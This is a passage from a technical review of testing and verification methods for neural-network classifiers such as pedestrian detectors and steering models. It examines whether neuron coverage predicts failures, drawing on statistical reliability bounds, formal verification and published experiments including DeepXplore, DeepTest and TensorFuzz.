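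If a program fails on a fraction θ of its inputs, the chance that n random tests reveal at least one failure is

P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

For partition testing, let class i have failure rate θᵢ and receive nᵢ tests. Then

P(partition) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation and found hardly any difference. Hamlet and Taylor thought this so counterintuitive that they repeated the work with other settings. The original setting had 25 classes, each with a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98% and otherwise a failure rate below 4.9%. One test per class found a failure in 75% of trials, compared with 66% for 25 random tests. Increasing the number of random tests to 32 made them as effective as the 25 partition tests. Across Hamlet and Taylor's variations on this model, random testing was always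 at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

The advantage of partition testing shrinks further as failures become rare. Partition testing does best when all the failures fall in a single class. With 50 equally likely classes, one test for each, and an overall failure rate θ of 1 in 100, half the inputs in that class fail. Partition testing then has a 50% chance of finding a failure, compared with 39% for 50 random tests. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, both methods have a chance of about 0.5%. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that, in this model, partitioning makes a real difference only when the number of classes is roughly 1/θ. A network with thousands of neurons can provide that many classes, but the failures must also be concentrated in a few of them, which is a harder requirement to meet.

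In other simulations, Hamlet and Taylor gave high failure rates to classes that random inputs seldom reach. The gap between partition and random testing then grew from 68% against 58% to 71% against 48%. Making the classes less homogeneous reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by 22% at most. They infer that partitioning helps when the tester already suspects where the failures are and samples those places more heavily, but that covering everything evenly, in the hope that the classes are homogeneous, gains little. For a pedestrian detector, this is a reason to prefer classes based on experience of what goes wrong, such as "partly hidden" or "reflective clothing at night", to classes based on the list of neurons. Classes based on neurons could work as well only if some neurons turned out to mark regions with many errors.

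Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied the conditions that make partitioning efficient. As Chen and colleagues summarise their results, partition testing can be better than random testing, equally good, or much worse. Suppose ten of a program's 1,000 possible inputs fail, and a tester divides the inputs into a class of 10 and a class of 990, then tries one from each. If the small class contains all ten failing inputs, the tester is certain to find a failure. If the large class contains them all, the chance is 10/990, or about 1%, compared with about 2% for two random tests, because the test from the small class cannot find a failure.

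Weyuker and Jeng also found that when all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. The two are equal when the failing inputs are spread evenly over the classes. Chen and Yu later extended this result to classes of unequal size, provided that the number of tests in each class is proportional to its size. Proportional sampling is the only allocation that guarantees partition testing is never worse than random testing wherever the failures are.

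Coverage criteria do not allocate tests in this way. They require one test for a neuron that responds to one image in 100,000, and one for a neuron that responds to every second image. This is sensible if the rare neuron responds to a dangerous situation, but if it responds to an odd texture in the sky, a different test would have been more useful. The coverage score is the same in both cases.

Hamlet and Taylor call partition testing an essential part of software development, and the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to appear in a random sample. But they object to inferring that software is reliable because a systematic test suite no longer finds anything. Once programmers have fixed the faults that a suite exposed, a passing result is weak evidence about the faults that remain. By their calculation, one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence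 only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. These results come from models, and Hamlet and Taylor say that experiments might prove the assumptions wrong. The models also treat classes as disjoint, but neuron groups overlap. Still, the results put the burden on anyone who proposes a new criterion to show that its classes are connected to likely failures.

### Stronger and weaker criteria

A weak coverage criterion can be replaced with a more demanding one. Sun and colleagues define criterion A as weaker than criterion B if every test suite that fully satisfies B also fully satisfies A. By this definition, neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, which is weaker than safety coverage.

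For the first step, sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons requires the second neuron to change sign between two tests. It must therefore be positive in one of them, and that test covers the neuron. For the second step, suppose two inputs would cover a given pair. For each input, a suite with full safety coverage contains a test with the same pattern of signs across the network. Sign-sign coverage depends only on signs, so those two tests also cover the pair.

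The ordering depends on Sun and colleagues' definition of neuron coverage, which uses a threshold of zero. At a threshold of 0.75, the first proof no longer works, because a neuron can change sign many times without its activation reaching 0.75. The ordering also applies only to complete coverage, and in practice most scores are incomplete. A suite with 60% sign-sign coverage may have higher or lower neuron coverage than a suite with 50% sign-sign coverage.

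The criteria cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Sun and colleagues treat the other criteria based on single neurons, including multisection coverage, as special cases of their family, given a suitable measure of how much an activation has changed. But full safety coverage does not guarantee full multisection coverage. In the one-neuron network, the tests at −1 and 1 cover both sign patterns but produce no activations in the upper half of the range.

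As sign-based criteria become stricter, they come closer to requiring every sign pattern. Combinatorial coverage starts with pairs of neurons, then triples, and when the group is the whole layer, its conditions are the layer's sign patterns. Path criteria also approach the full set of patterns as the paths get longer and the tester considers more of them together. At a million tests a second, trying one input for each pattern of just 100 neurons would take about 40 million billion years. Some patterns may be impossible for any input to produce, but it is difficult to find out which. Sun and colleagues cite a result that full safety coverage is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

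Even this would not be enough, because the one-neuron network had full safety coverage and was still wrong on a quarter of its inputs. In larger networks, the answer can also change within a single pattern.

Refinement leads to a guarantee only when the tests are so close together that the network's answer cannot change between them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes how a tester can achieve this by dividing the input space into small boxes and trying one input in each. How small the boxes must be depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. In the one-neuron network, the activation changes by at most 1 when x changes by 1. A test at x = 1 gives an activation of 1, so the answer cannot switch to "no" anywhere between 0 and 2. With boxes this small, testing becomes an exhaustive search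 and its result is a proof. The proof only establishes what the network answers, so the tester still has to know the correct answers.

### Proof for a bounded region

Formal verification aims for such a proof directly, usually for a small region. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) start from one image. The user specifies a region around it, for example all images within a certain distance, and a set of manipulations that should make no difference, such as scratches or a slight change in camera angle. They call the network's decision safe if no combination of these manipulations within the region changes the class.

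The region may contain infinitely many points, so Huang and colleagues divide it into steps. They call a manipulation minimal if it is so small that checking its two end points would reveal any change of class between them. When every step is minimal, checking the end points makes the search exhaustive. Searching all the pixels in unit steps would be impractical, so the method carries the region and the manipulations forward into deeper layers and searches there, using a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can hold at the same time. The search either finds an image that the network classifies differently or guarantees that the region contains none for those manipulations.

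No coverage criterion short of exhaustive search offers as strong a guarantee as the verifier. Even when the coverage score is high, the next image may be misclassified, while the verifier rules out misclassification within the region it checks. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes every point in the region has the same true class. The verifier cannot check this assumption because it has no access to the true classes.

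The one-neuron network shows how a proven constant answer can still be wrong. A verifier would prove that the answer is always "yes" within 0.5 of x = 1, where "yes" is correct. It would prove the same within 0.5 of x = 3, where "yes" is always wrong. It would also prove a constant "yes" around x = 1.9, although the correct answer changes at 2, so "yes" is wrong in part of that region. Checking the label of the central image would reveal the error at x = 3. Avoiding the error around x = 1.9 requires a region small enough that the correct answer cannot change inside it.

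Verifying small regions around individual images does not cover a network's whole operating domain. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. If every number can move up or down by one step, the region contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, far more than anyone could test one by one. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, so even a billion such regions would cover a negligible share of them. Most of those images are noise, and a fairer comparison would count only plausible street scenes. Even then, the next street scene that a car meets will usually differ from every verified image by much more than one brightness step.

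Verification also takes a lot of computation, and the survey notes that it is NP-hard even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs. The survey distinguishes several kinds of guarantee that researchers have accepted in exchange for speed. Some methods give a yes or no answer. Others prove upper or lower limits on the network's behaviour, and some of these limits tighten as the program runs longer. Where a mathematical proof isn't feasible, some methods give a statistical guarantee with a margin of error.

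Huang and colleagues also leave out how likely each image is. Their definition concerns single decisions, so a rare decision counts as much as a common one. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) accept local proofs as evidence for low-level claims but judge them insufficient by themselves to justify a claim about a whole system's safety. For that, they use the probability of failure in use.

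### Random tests from the operating domain

To bound this probability, a tester can draw inputs at random from the conditions of actual use and count the failures. If the failure rate is θ, a run of n independent tests without a failure has probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

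For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%. The formula doesn't include the number of neurons, the number of layers or coverage, so the bound is the same whether the tests activated 30% of the neurons or all of them. The formula also doesn't require homogeneity. Inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong can be mixed together in any way, because the sample estimates how often the network gets one wrong.

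The price is the number of tests, which grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Hamlet and Taylor use the last of these figures, 4.6 million, to show how far ordinary test suites are from inspiring confidence. Someone also has to judge each result. For a detector, this requires a person or another trusted source to identify where the pedestrians are in every image.

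The bound holds only if the tests are independent, and camera images often are not. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if these all show the same street in the same light, they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. The tests must also follow the distribution of inputs in actual use, so the bound no longer applies once a tester discards images that add no coverage or creates new ones to activate neurons not yet covered.

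Chen and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that anyone can know the distribution of use. A new product may have no usage data, its use can change during its life, and different customers use the same software differently. Some researchers they cite go further and argue that software quality should not depend on typical use at all, since a system must also handle rare events.

This last objection is serious for pedestrian detection because the bound applies to an average. Suppose that one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair and that a detector misses all of them and nobody else. Its failure rate is 0.05%, and it has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 random tests without a failure. Even if it fails one, the tester may not recognise the pattern from a single miss. A tester who suspects this weakness would do much better to collect 100 images of people in wheelchairs. Partition testing works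 best in cases like this, where the tester has a reason for choosing the class.

Prior evidence can let an assessor conclude more from the same sample. Zhao and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the results of a run of tests with whatever limited prior belief the assessor can defend. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, and filling in the details can introduce unintended optimism. The conservative version uses only what the assessor is willing to state and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

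As an example, let an assessor be 90% sure, from the way the network was built and checked, that its failure rate is at most 0.01%. The claim to support is that the rate is at most 0.1%. In the least favourable case, the 90% sits exactly at 0.01% and the other 10% sits just above 0.1%. A network with the lower rate passes 3,000 tests with probability 74%, and one with the higher rate passes with probability 5%. After 3,000 tests without failure, confidence in the claim is therefore

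(0.9 × 0.74) / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99%

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior belief can come from work throughout development, including proofs of robustness. Coverage could in principle contribute too, but an assessor would have to explain why a higher coverage score should raise the prior belief from, say, 80% to 90%. That explanation requires a link between coverage and performance, which is in question.

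Their method also assumes that the tests are independent and that neither the network nor its conditions of use change. They think dependence between tests probably has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but they call for more study. They regard changes in use as a major challenge for any argument that relies on experience in the field.

### Cells weighted by expected use

Region verification gives detailed knowledge of a few places, and random sampling gives an average that hides where the failures are. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a group that includes Zhao, combine the two. They divide the input space into m small cells and write the failure rate as a weighted sum:

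λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from cell i, and Opᵢ is the probability that an input encountered in use falls into that cell. If the one-neuron network's eight cells of width 1 are equally likely, λ is 2/8, or 25%, because the network misclassifies every input in two of them. If inputs above 2 make up only 1% of use, λ drops to 1%.

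Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on artificial data, where each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes. There are four steps:

1. Choose the size of the cells. The closest two data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers use cells with sides of 0.004, on the assumption that all points in such a cell share one true label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
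2. Estimate how likely each cell is in use. They place a small hill of probability on every recorded data point and add up the hills.
3. Estimate the failure rate within each cell, by drawing random points from it and comparing the network's answers with the cell's label. If a cell turns out to contain data points with different labels, they count it as entirely wrong, to be on the safe side.
4. Add up the weighted results and compute an upper bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

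Dong and colleagues use a weaker form of the homogeneity premise. They assume that all inputs in a cell have the same correct output, and then measure whether the network is right throughout the cell. Coverage criteria do not include this measurement. Their assumption is also better supported, because it rests on observed distances between real data points, although new data may contain a closer pair.

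The method is weakest in empty cells, which have no recorded data and therefore no known label. Dong and colleagues label each one by majority vote of the network's predictions at random points in the cell. They justify this by assuming that the network does better than chance in every cell. But where the network is consistently wrong, as the one-neuron network is for inputs above 2, the vote gives the wrong label and the method counts the cell as free of errors.

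Their results suggest that this matters. For the worked example, they estimated a failure rate of 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.490%, but the classifier got 1.8% of the held-out test points wrong. On a second artificial dataset, with sparse data, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error was 8.0%. On a third, with dense data, the two were closer, at 0.52% and 0.79%. A sparse dataset leaves more cells empty, so uncounted errors in those cells would produce this pattern, though other causes are possible. Whatever the cause, an upper bound well below the observed error rate is a reason for caution.

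With images, there are too many cells to evaluate. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, and splitting the range of each in two produces about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, estimate in this smaller space how common different kinds of image are, and evaluate a random selection of regions around images instead of all the cells. This makes the calculation feasible but adds assumptions, including that the selection of regions is the main source of uncertainty. They list seven assumptions in total, one of which is that the recorded data represent actual use. They concede this may not hold, because developers often balance their training data across classes.

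### Unlabelled images from a new domain

All of these methods need correct labels for some inputs from the conditions of use, or an assumption that replaces them. Coverage needs no labels, which makes it attractive when a system moves to a new city and nobody has labeled images from there yet. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines what can be learned about accuracy from such images.

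To make the problem as easy as possible, Garg and colleagues assume that the developer knows exactly how often each input occurs with each label in the original domain and how often each input occurs in the new one, and lacks only the new domain's labels. They prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy in the new domain can be determined if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift fix the probability of each label for each input there. Determining a classifier's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new domain.

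A small example shows why. A detector looks at patches of an image and answers "person" whenever it sees a dark upright shape. In the original city 20% of the patches show a person. The shape appears in 90% of the patches with a person and 10% of those without, so the detector is right 90% of the time, and 26% of all patches contain the shape. In the new city this share is 50%. At least three explanations fit:

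- There are more people. Half of the patches now show a person, and the shape is as common as before among patches with people and among patches without. Accuracy is still 90%.
- A patch with the shape is as likely to show a person as before, at 69%, and so is a patch without it, at 3%. There are simply more shapes. Accuracy is 83%.
- There are no more people than before, but the new city has many dark bollards. Accuracy is 66%.

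The detector can receive identical patches in all three cases. It then produces the same activations, so any statistic computed from them has the same value, including neuron coverage, surprise and the spread of a layer. No refinement of the criterion can tell the cases apart, because they differ only in their labels.

The problem can be solved if the developer makes an assumption about the shift. The first explanation is an example of label shift, where the frequency of the classes changes but each class looks the same as before. The second is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the meaning of each input does not, and every kind of input in the new domain already occurred in the old one. In both cases, the developer can estimate the accuracy by reweighting the labelled data from the original domain to match the new one. However, Garg and colleagues show that a method that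 is right under one of these shifts gives the wrong answer under the other. The developer cannot tell from the unlabelled images which of the two has happened.

Despite the theorem, estimates from unlabelled data can still be accurate. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from the network's confidence in its answers. Using labelled data from the original domain, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of images above it equals the network's accuracy. If the network is right on 90% of those images, 90% of them lie above the threshold. If only 80% of the images from the new domain exceed the same threshold, they predict an accuracy of 80%. Across several image and language datasets, with shifts that ranged from added noise to new subgroups within a class, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works only when confidence keeps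 the same relation to correctness in the new domain. To check this, a developer needs either some labels from the new domain or knowledge of what has changed there.

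## Experiments that generate tests to raise coverage

Theory leaves open whether some neurons mark regions where a network makes many mistakes. Researchers can test this by altering ordinary inputs until inactive neurons fire, then counting the failures among the altered inputs. In the usual procedure, as Guo and colleagues describe it, a program repeatedly picks a seed input, alters it, runs the network on the result, and uses the change in coverage to choose which inputs to alter next and how. It stops when coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out. The rationale is that tests with higher coverage are more likely to reveal errors, but in 2025 Guo and colleagues still listed the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

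### Networks that disagree

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to test several networks for the same task at once. Suppose three networks all classify a photograph as a car. DeepXplore picks one of them at random and alters the photograph to increase this score:

score = (the other networks' total confidence in "car") − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in "car") + λ₂ × (activation of an inactive neuron)

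The score rises as the chosen network moves towards a different answer while the others keep theirs, and as a neuron that no test has yet activated comes closer to firing. The weight λ₂ sets how much coverage counts towards the score. DeepXplore computes how the score depends on each pixel, shifts the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats until the networks disagree.

Without restrictions, these steps could produce images that no camera would take. In most of the image experiments, Pei and colleagues therefore required every pixel to become brighter or darker by the same amount. In others, DeepXplore could change only one rectangle of the image, or add small dark patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, it could add but not remove entries in the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app would still work.

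DeepXplore uses disagreement between networks in place of a correct label. If one network labels an image "car" and another labels it "face", at least one is wrong, and nobody has to look at the image to know that. But this method misses every mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought such mistakes unlikely, because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But in their experiments, the three networks for each task had learned from the same dataset, so a gap in it could lead all three to the same mistake. The networks also have to differ enough to disagree. When the training sets of two LeNet-1 networks differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

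Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: reading digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. Starting from 2,000 seed inputs for each network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which networks for the same task disagreed. For the three steering networks, the counts were 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930. The generated inputs produced neuron coverage that was on average 34.4% higher than the same number of ordinary test inputs did, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples did. Adding 100 of the generated digits to the training data, labelled with the networks' majority answer, improved accuracy by 1–3% more than adding 100 ordinary or adversarial ones.

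DeepXplore also needed only 35 seed images and about 45 seconds to cover every neuron outside the fully connected layers of the three ImageNet networks. A tester who stopped at full coverage would therefore finish in under a minute. Pei and colleagues excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

### Steering in rain and fog

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested one network at a time, so they could not rely on disagreement between networks. Instead they used metamorphic testing, which alters inputs in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, a car should steer through a bend at much the same angle in fog as in clear weather. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, give examples from other fields. A speech recogniser should produce the same sentence over different background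 noises, and a malware detector should not change its verdict when someone disguises the code without changing what it does. They acknowledge that their tools check such properties only on individual inputs, in the hope that the results generalise.

Tian and colleagues examined Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three steering networks that had placed well in a public competition. An altered image passes if

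(human driver's angle − network's angle for the altered image)² ≤ λ × (network's mean squared error on the original images)

The human steering angle comes from the recording of the original drive, so nobody has to label the altered images. The tolerance λ is necessary because a car can safely take a bend at slightly different angles. Based on the figures reported for Chauffeur, λ = 5 allows an error of about 14 degrees. The number of failures depends heavily on λ. For simple alterations such as blurring or shifting the image, DeepTest reported 23,391 failures with λ = 1, 330 with λ = 5 and 3 with λ = 10.

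Some alterations change the correct answer. If a tester rotates a road scene by 30 degrees, the correct steering is no longer clear. Tian and colleagues therefore counted a simple alteration only if the network's average error on all images with that alteration stayed close to its error on the originals. This removes many false alarms, but it also discards any alteration that the network handles badly on most images, and those failures may be a systematic weakness.

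To raise coverage, DeepTest applies two randomly chosen alterations to a seed image. If the result activates new neurons, DeepTest keeps the image, tries the same alterations again first, and later alters the new image further. After a set number of failed attempts it moves on to another image. Tian and colleagues compared this guided search with 7,000 images that each had a single alteration, all made from the same 100 seeds:

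| Network | Coverage, original images | Coverage, single alterations | Coverage, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search needed far fewer images, 254 for Chauffeur and 221 for Epoch. But its images combined several alterations, which could by itself explain some of the gain.

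DeepTest reported 6,339 failures at λ = 5, of which a manual check identified 130 as false alarms. Only 820 failures, or 13%, came from the guided search. Fog accounted for 4,448, most of them in Rambo, and rain for 741. Tian and colleagues had added the fog and rain with photo-editing software, without using coverage. They retrained Epoch on fog and rain images, not the guided ones, which reduced its squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. DeepTest is therefore much better evidence for testing with realistic weather than for neuron coverage.

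### Searching for unfamiliar activations

Fuzzing is a method from ordinary software testing in which a program makes random changes to inputs and keeps those that exercise new code. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) adapted it to neural networks in *TensorFuzz*. They rejected neuron coverage as too easy to satisfy, since 25 random digits can bring it close to 100%. TensorFuzz instead compares the activations for a new input, often only those of the last layers, with all those it has stored. If the nearest stored set is more than a chosen distance away, the input counts as new coverage, and TensorFuzz keeps it for further changes.

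The tester also specifies what counts as a failure. In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow deliberately gave a digit classifier an unsafe formula that could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset triggered the fault. TensorFuzz triggered it in all ten runs, but random search did not trigger it in any of ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

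Another experiment compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory. The two gave the same answers for all 10,000 test images. When TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, it found disagreements for about 70% of the images it tried. Random search with the same number of changes found none. TensorFuzz also did better than random search in a small test on generated text. In a later version of *TensorFuzz*, Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) used the method to find broken loss functions in popular public code.

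### Separating coverage from the alterations

When altered images raise coverage and cause failures, the alteration alone may explain the failures. Suppose a tester darkens 1,000 street images until new neurons fire, and the detector then misses people in 300 of them. Darkening the images just as much without measuring coverage might also have produced 300 failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised this objection early. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define. It concludes that the reported failures are more likely due to the adversarial search than to high coverage.

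A fair test runs the same search with and without coverage guidance. Both runs need the same seeds, the same permitted alterations, the same computing budget and the same rule for recognising a failure. DeepTest includes no such comparison of failures, but DeepXplore does. Pei and colleagues ran it on 2,000 digits with λ₂ = 0, which removes coverage from the score, and again with λ₂ = 1. They repeated this three times:

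| Run | Disagreements without / with guidance | Neuron coverage without / with | Average distance from seed without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 / 776 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 237.9 / 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 / 680 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 194.6 / 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 / 658 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 170.8 / 182.7 |

Guiding DeepXplore by neuron coverage reduced the number of disagreements it found between networks by 12% overall and raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. Pei and colleagues argue that the count is a poor measure because many slight variations of one image can fail for the same reason. That is fair, but they also regard the larger distances between generated images and their seeds as a sign of more varied tests. The distance is the sum of the pixel differences, and in this experiment DeepXplore could only brighten or darken whole images, so a larger distance probably means a larger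 change in brightness. It does not show that the tests exposed more kinds of weakness.

TensorFuzz reports the strongest result for coverage guidance over random search, which found nothing in two of the experiments. But TensorFuzz keeps altered images and alters them again, so changes can build up over many rounds. Odena and Goodfellow do not say whether their random search did the same. If it altered only the original digits, some of TensorFuzz's advantage may have come from accumulated changes rather than from guidance. A better control would keep the same number of altered images but choose them at random. Guidance plausibly still helped, because numerical faults tend to occur at extreme values inside the network, and a search for unfamiliar activations is well suited to reaching them. That would make guidance useful for finding arithmetic faults, but wouldn't show that it finds people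 whom a detector misses.

### Coverage as a second goal of an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger test. They started with two standard methods for producing adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the network's loss, while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change that makes the network err. To both they added a regulariser, which is an extra term that rewards or penalises some property of the solution. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the method then minimises

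size of the change + c × attack loss + λ × (sum over layers of D)

The attack loss falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer, and c sets its weight. D measures how uneven a layer's activations are. Penalising unevenness pulls every neuron's activation towards the layer's average, which can make inactive neurons fire. With λ = 0, the attack has no coverage term and serves as the control. The other values of λ ranged from 1 to 100,000.

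Harel-Canada and colleagues used eight networks, of which four read digits, two classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two steer a car. For each setting, they altered a suite of 100 images drawn equally from all classes, then measured its neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. This produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. At a threshold of 0.2, the regulariser raised coverage by an average of 17% relative to the original images. On one steering network, however, average coverage fell at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

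They then checked whether suites with higher coverage were better in three respects:

- Defect detection is the share of altered images that the network gets wrong.
- Naturalness is how realistic the images are. Two standard scores estimate this with a separate network trained on photographs. The digits are left out because these scores do not suit them.
- Output impartiality is how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes. A suite that drives every answer towards "truck" exercises little of the network's behaviour.

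Harel-Canada and colleagues used eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, which gives 64 correlations for defect detection. They also report 64 results for each of the other properties, and call a correlation strong if it is at least 0.7.

| Property | Strong correlation in favour of coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
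| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The two strong positive results for defect detection, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same digit network under the same attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about coverage by changing only the threshold. Of the 33 negative results, only one is strong and some are close to zero, so not all of them are evidence of harm. The correlations suggest that coverage has no dependable relation to the number of failures.

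The comparison across values of λ is more direct:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

The more weight the search gave to coverage, the fewer failures it found. This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal for this kind of search, although almost any additional goal would probably make an attack less successful. The results for impartiality have a more specific explanation, because Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising coverage pushed the altered images towards classes that activate more neurons.

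They describe their result as a lack of correlation, not of causation, and do not call neuron coverage useless. They warn that researchers who generate tests simply to increase coverage may sacrifice other things they want from a test suite. The experiment is also limited because each correlation combines suites with different attack settings, such as the maximum change per pixel, and these settings can affect coverage and attack success independently. It also counts only failures caused by adversarial changes, which may differ from the failures that a hidden body or unusual clothing would cause.

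*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study by Yan and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. They found that DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer similar to TensorFuzz, was less effective than PGD. When they retrained networks on DeepHunter's tests, higher coverage did not bring a corresponding improvement in the networks' quality. The comparison with PGD does not isolate the effect of coverage, though, because the two methods also search in different ways.

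### Retraining a person detector

Even if guided tests reveal fewer failures, they might be better for training. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) examined this in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, using YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, and CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes. They trained the detector on about 10,000 images and set aside 5,000 for finding failures and 4,370 for the final evaluation.

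The researchers altered images from the set of 5,000 and counted a failure when the detector's average precision on the altered image was at most 60% of its value on the original, or at most 30% in a stricter version. In the guided condition, the altered image also had to produce higher coverage than the original. They tried neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage and a combination of the last two. For natural alterations, they changed brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, and flipped, shifted, scaled or cropped the image. They then made further alterations to the images that had caused failures. For adversarial alterations, they used the Daedalus attack, which makes the detector output many false boxes.

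Pavlitskaya and colleagues retrained the detector on the original training data plus the failures. For each type of alteration, this gave eight detectors with a coverage condition and two without. The table shows the average improvement in mean average precision, relative to the original detector:

| Alterations used to find failures | Images in the final evaluation | With coverage condition | Without coverage condition |
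|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Natural | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |

On unaltered images, the original detector scored 43.45%, so an improvement of 26% brings it to about 55%. Retraining helped in every case, but adding the coverage condition produced no significant gain. In five of the six comparisons, the average was slightly higher without it, though these differences are too small to show that coverage does harm. Detectors retrained on natural alterations with a coverage condition improved by 51% to 66% on adversarial images, while the two retrained without one improved by 58% and 69%.

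Part of the improvement over the original detector may come from more data. When an altered image caused a failure, Pavlitskaya and colleagues added both that image and its unaltered version to the training set, and the detector had seen neither before. This does not explain why the two conditions did not differ, but the coverage condition could be at a disadvantage for a related reason. The coverage requirement can only exclude failures that would otherwise count, so detectors in that condition may have had fewer new images to learn from.

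The coverage condition also provided fairly weak guidance. It filtered images after the alteration and did not steer the search, and it compared each altered image only with its own original. An image could therefore qualify by activating neurons that hundreds of other tests had already covered. A search might do better if it rewarded images for adding to the coverage of the whole suite, or if it used a criterion such as NLC, which measures how widely activations spread. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested neither, but their result shows that a developer can make a person detector considerably more robust without measuring coverage.

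## Do higher-coverage test suites find more faults?

Even if neuron coverage is a poor target for a program that alters images, it may still be a useful measure of test suites built in other ways. To find out, researchers measure the coverage of many suites and check whether those with higher coverage reveal more wrong answers, or improve a network more when developers retrain it on them. In an early study, *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) found that adding adversarial examples to an ordinary test suite raised its score on their criteria. They took this as a sign that higher coverage goes with a better chance of finding defects. The inventors of surprise coverage argued similarly. But besides having higher coverage, the enlarged suites contained more tests, and the added tests were unusual.

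### More tests or better tests

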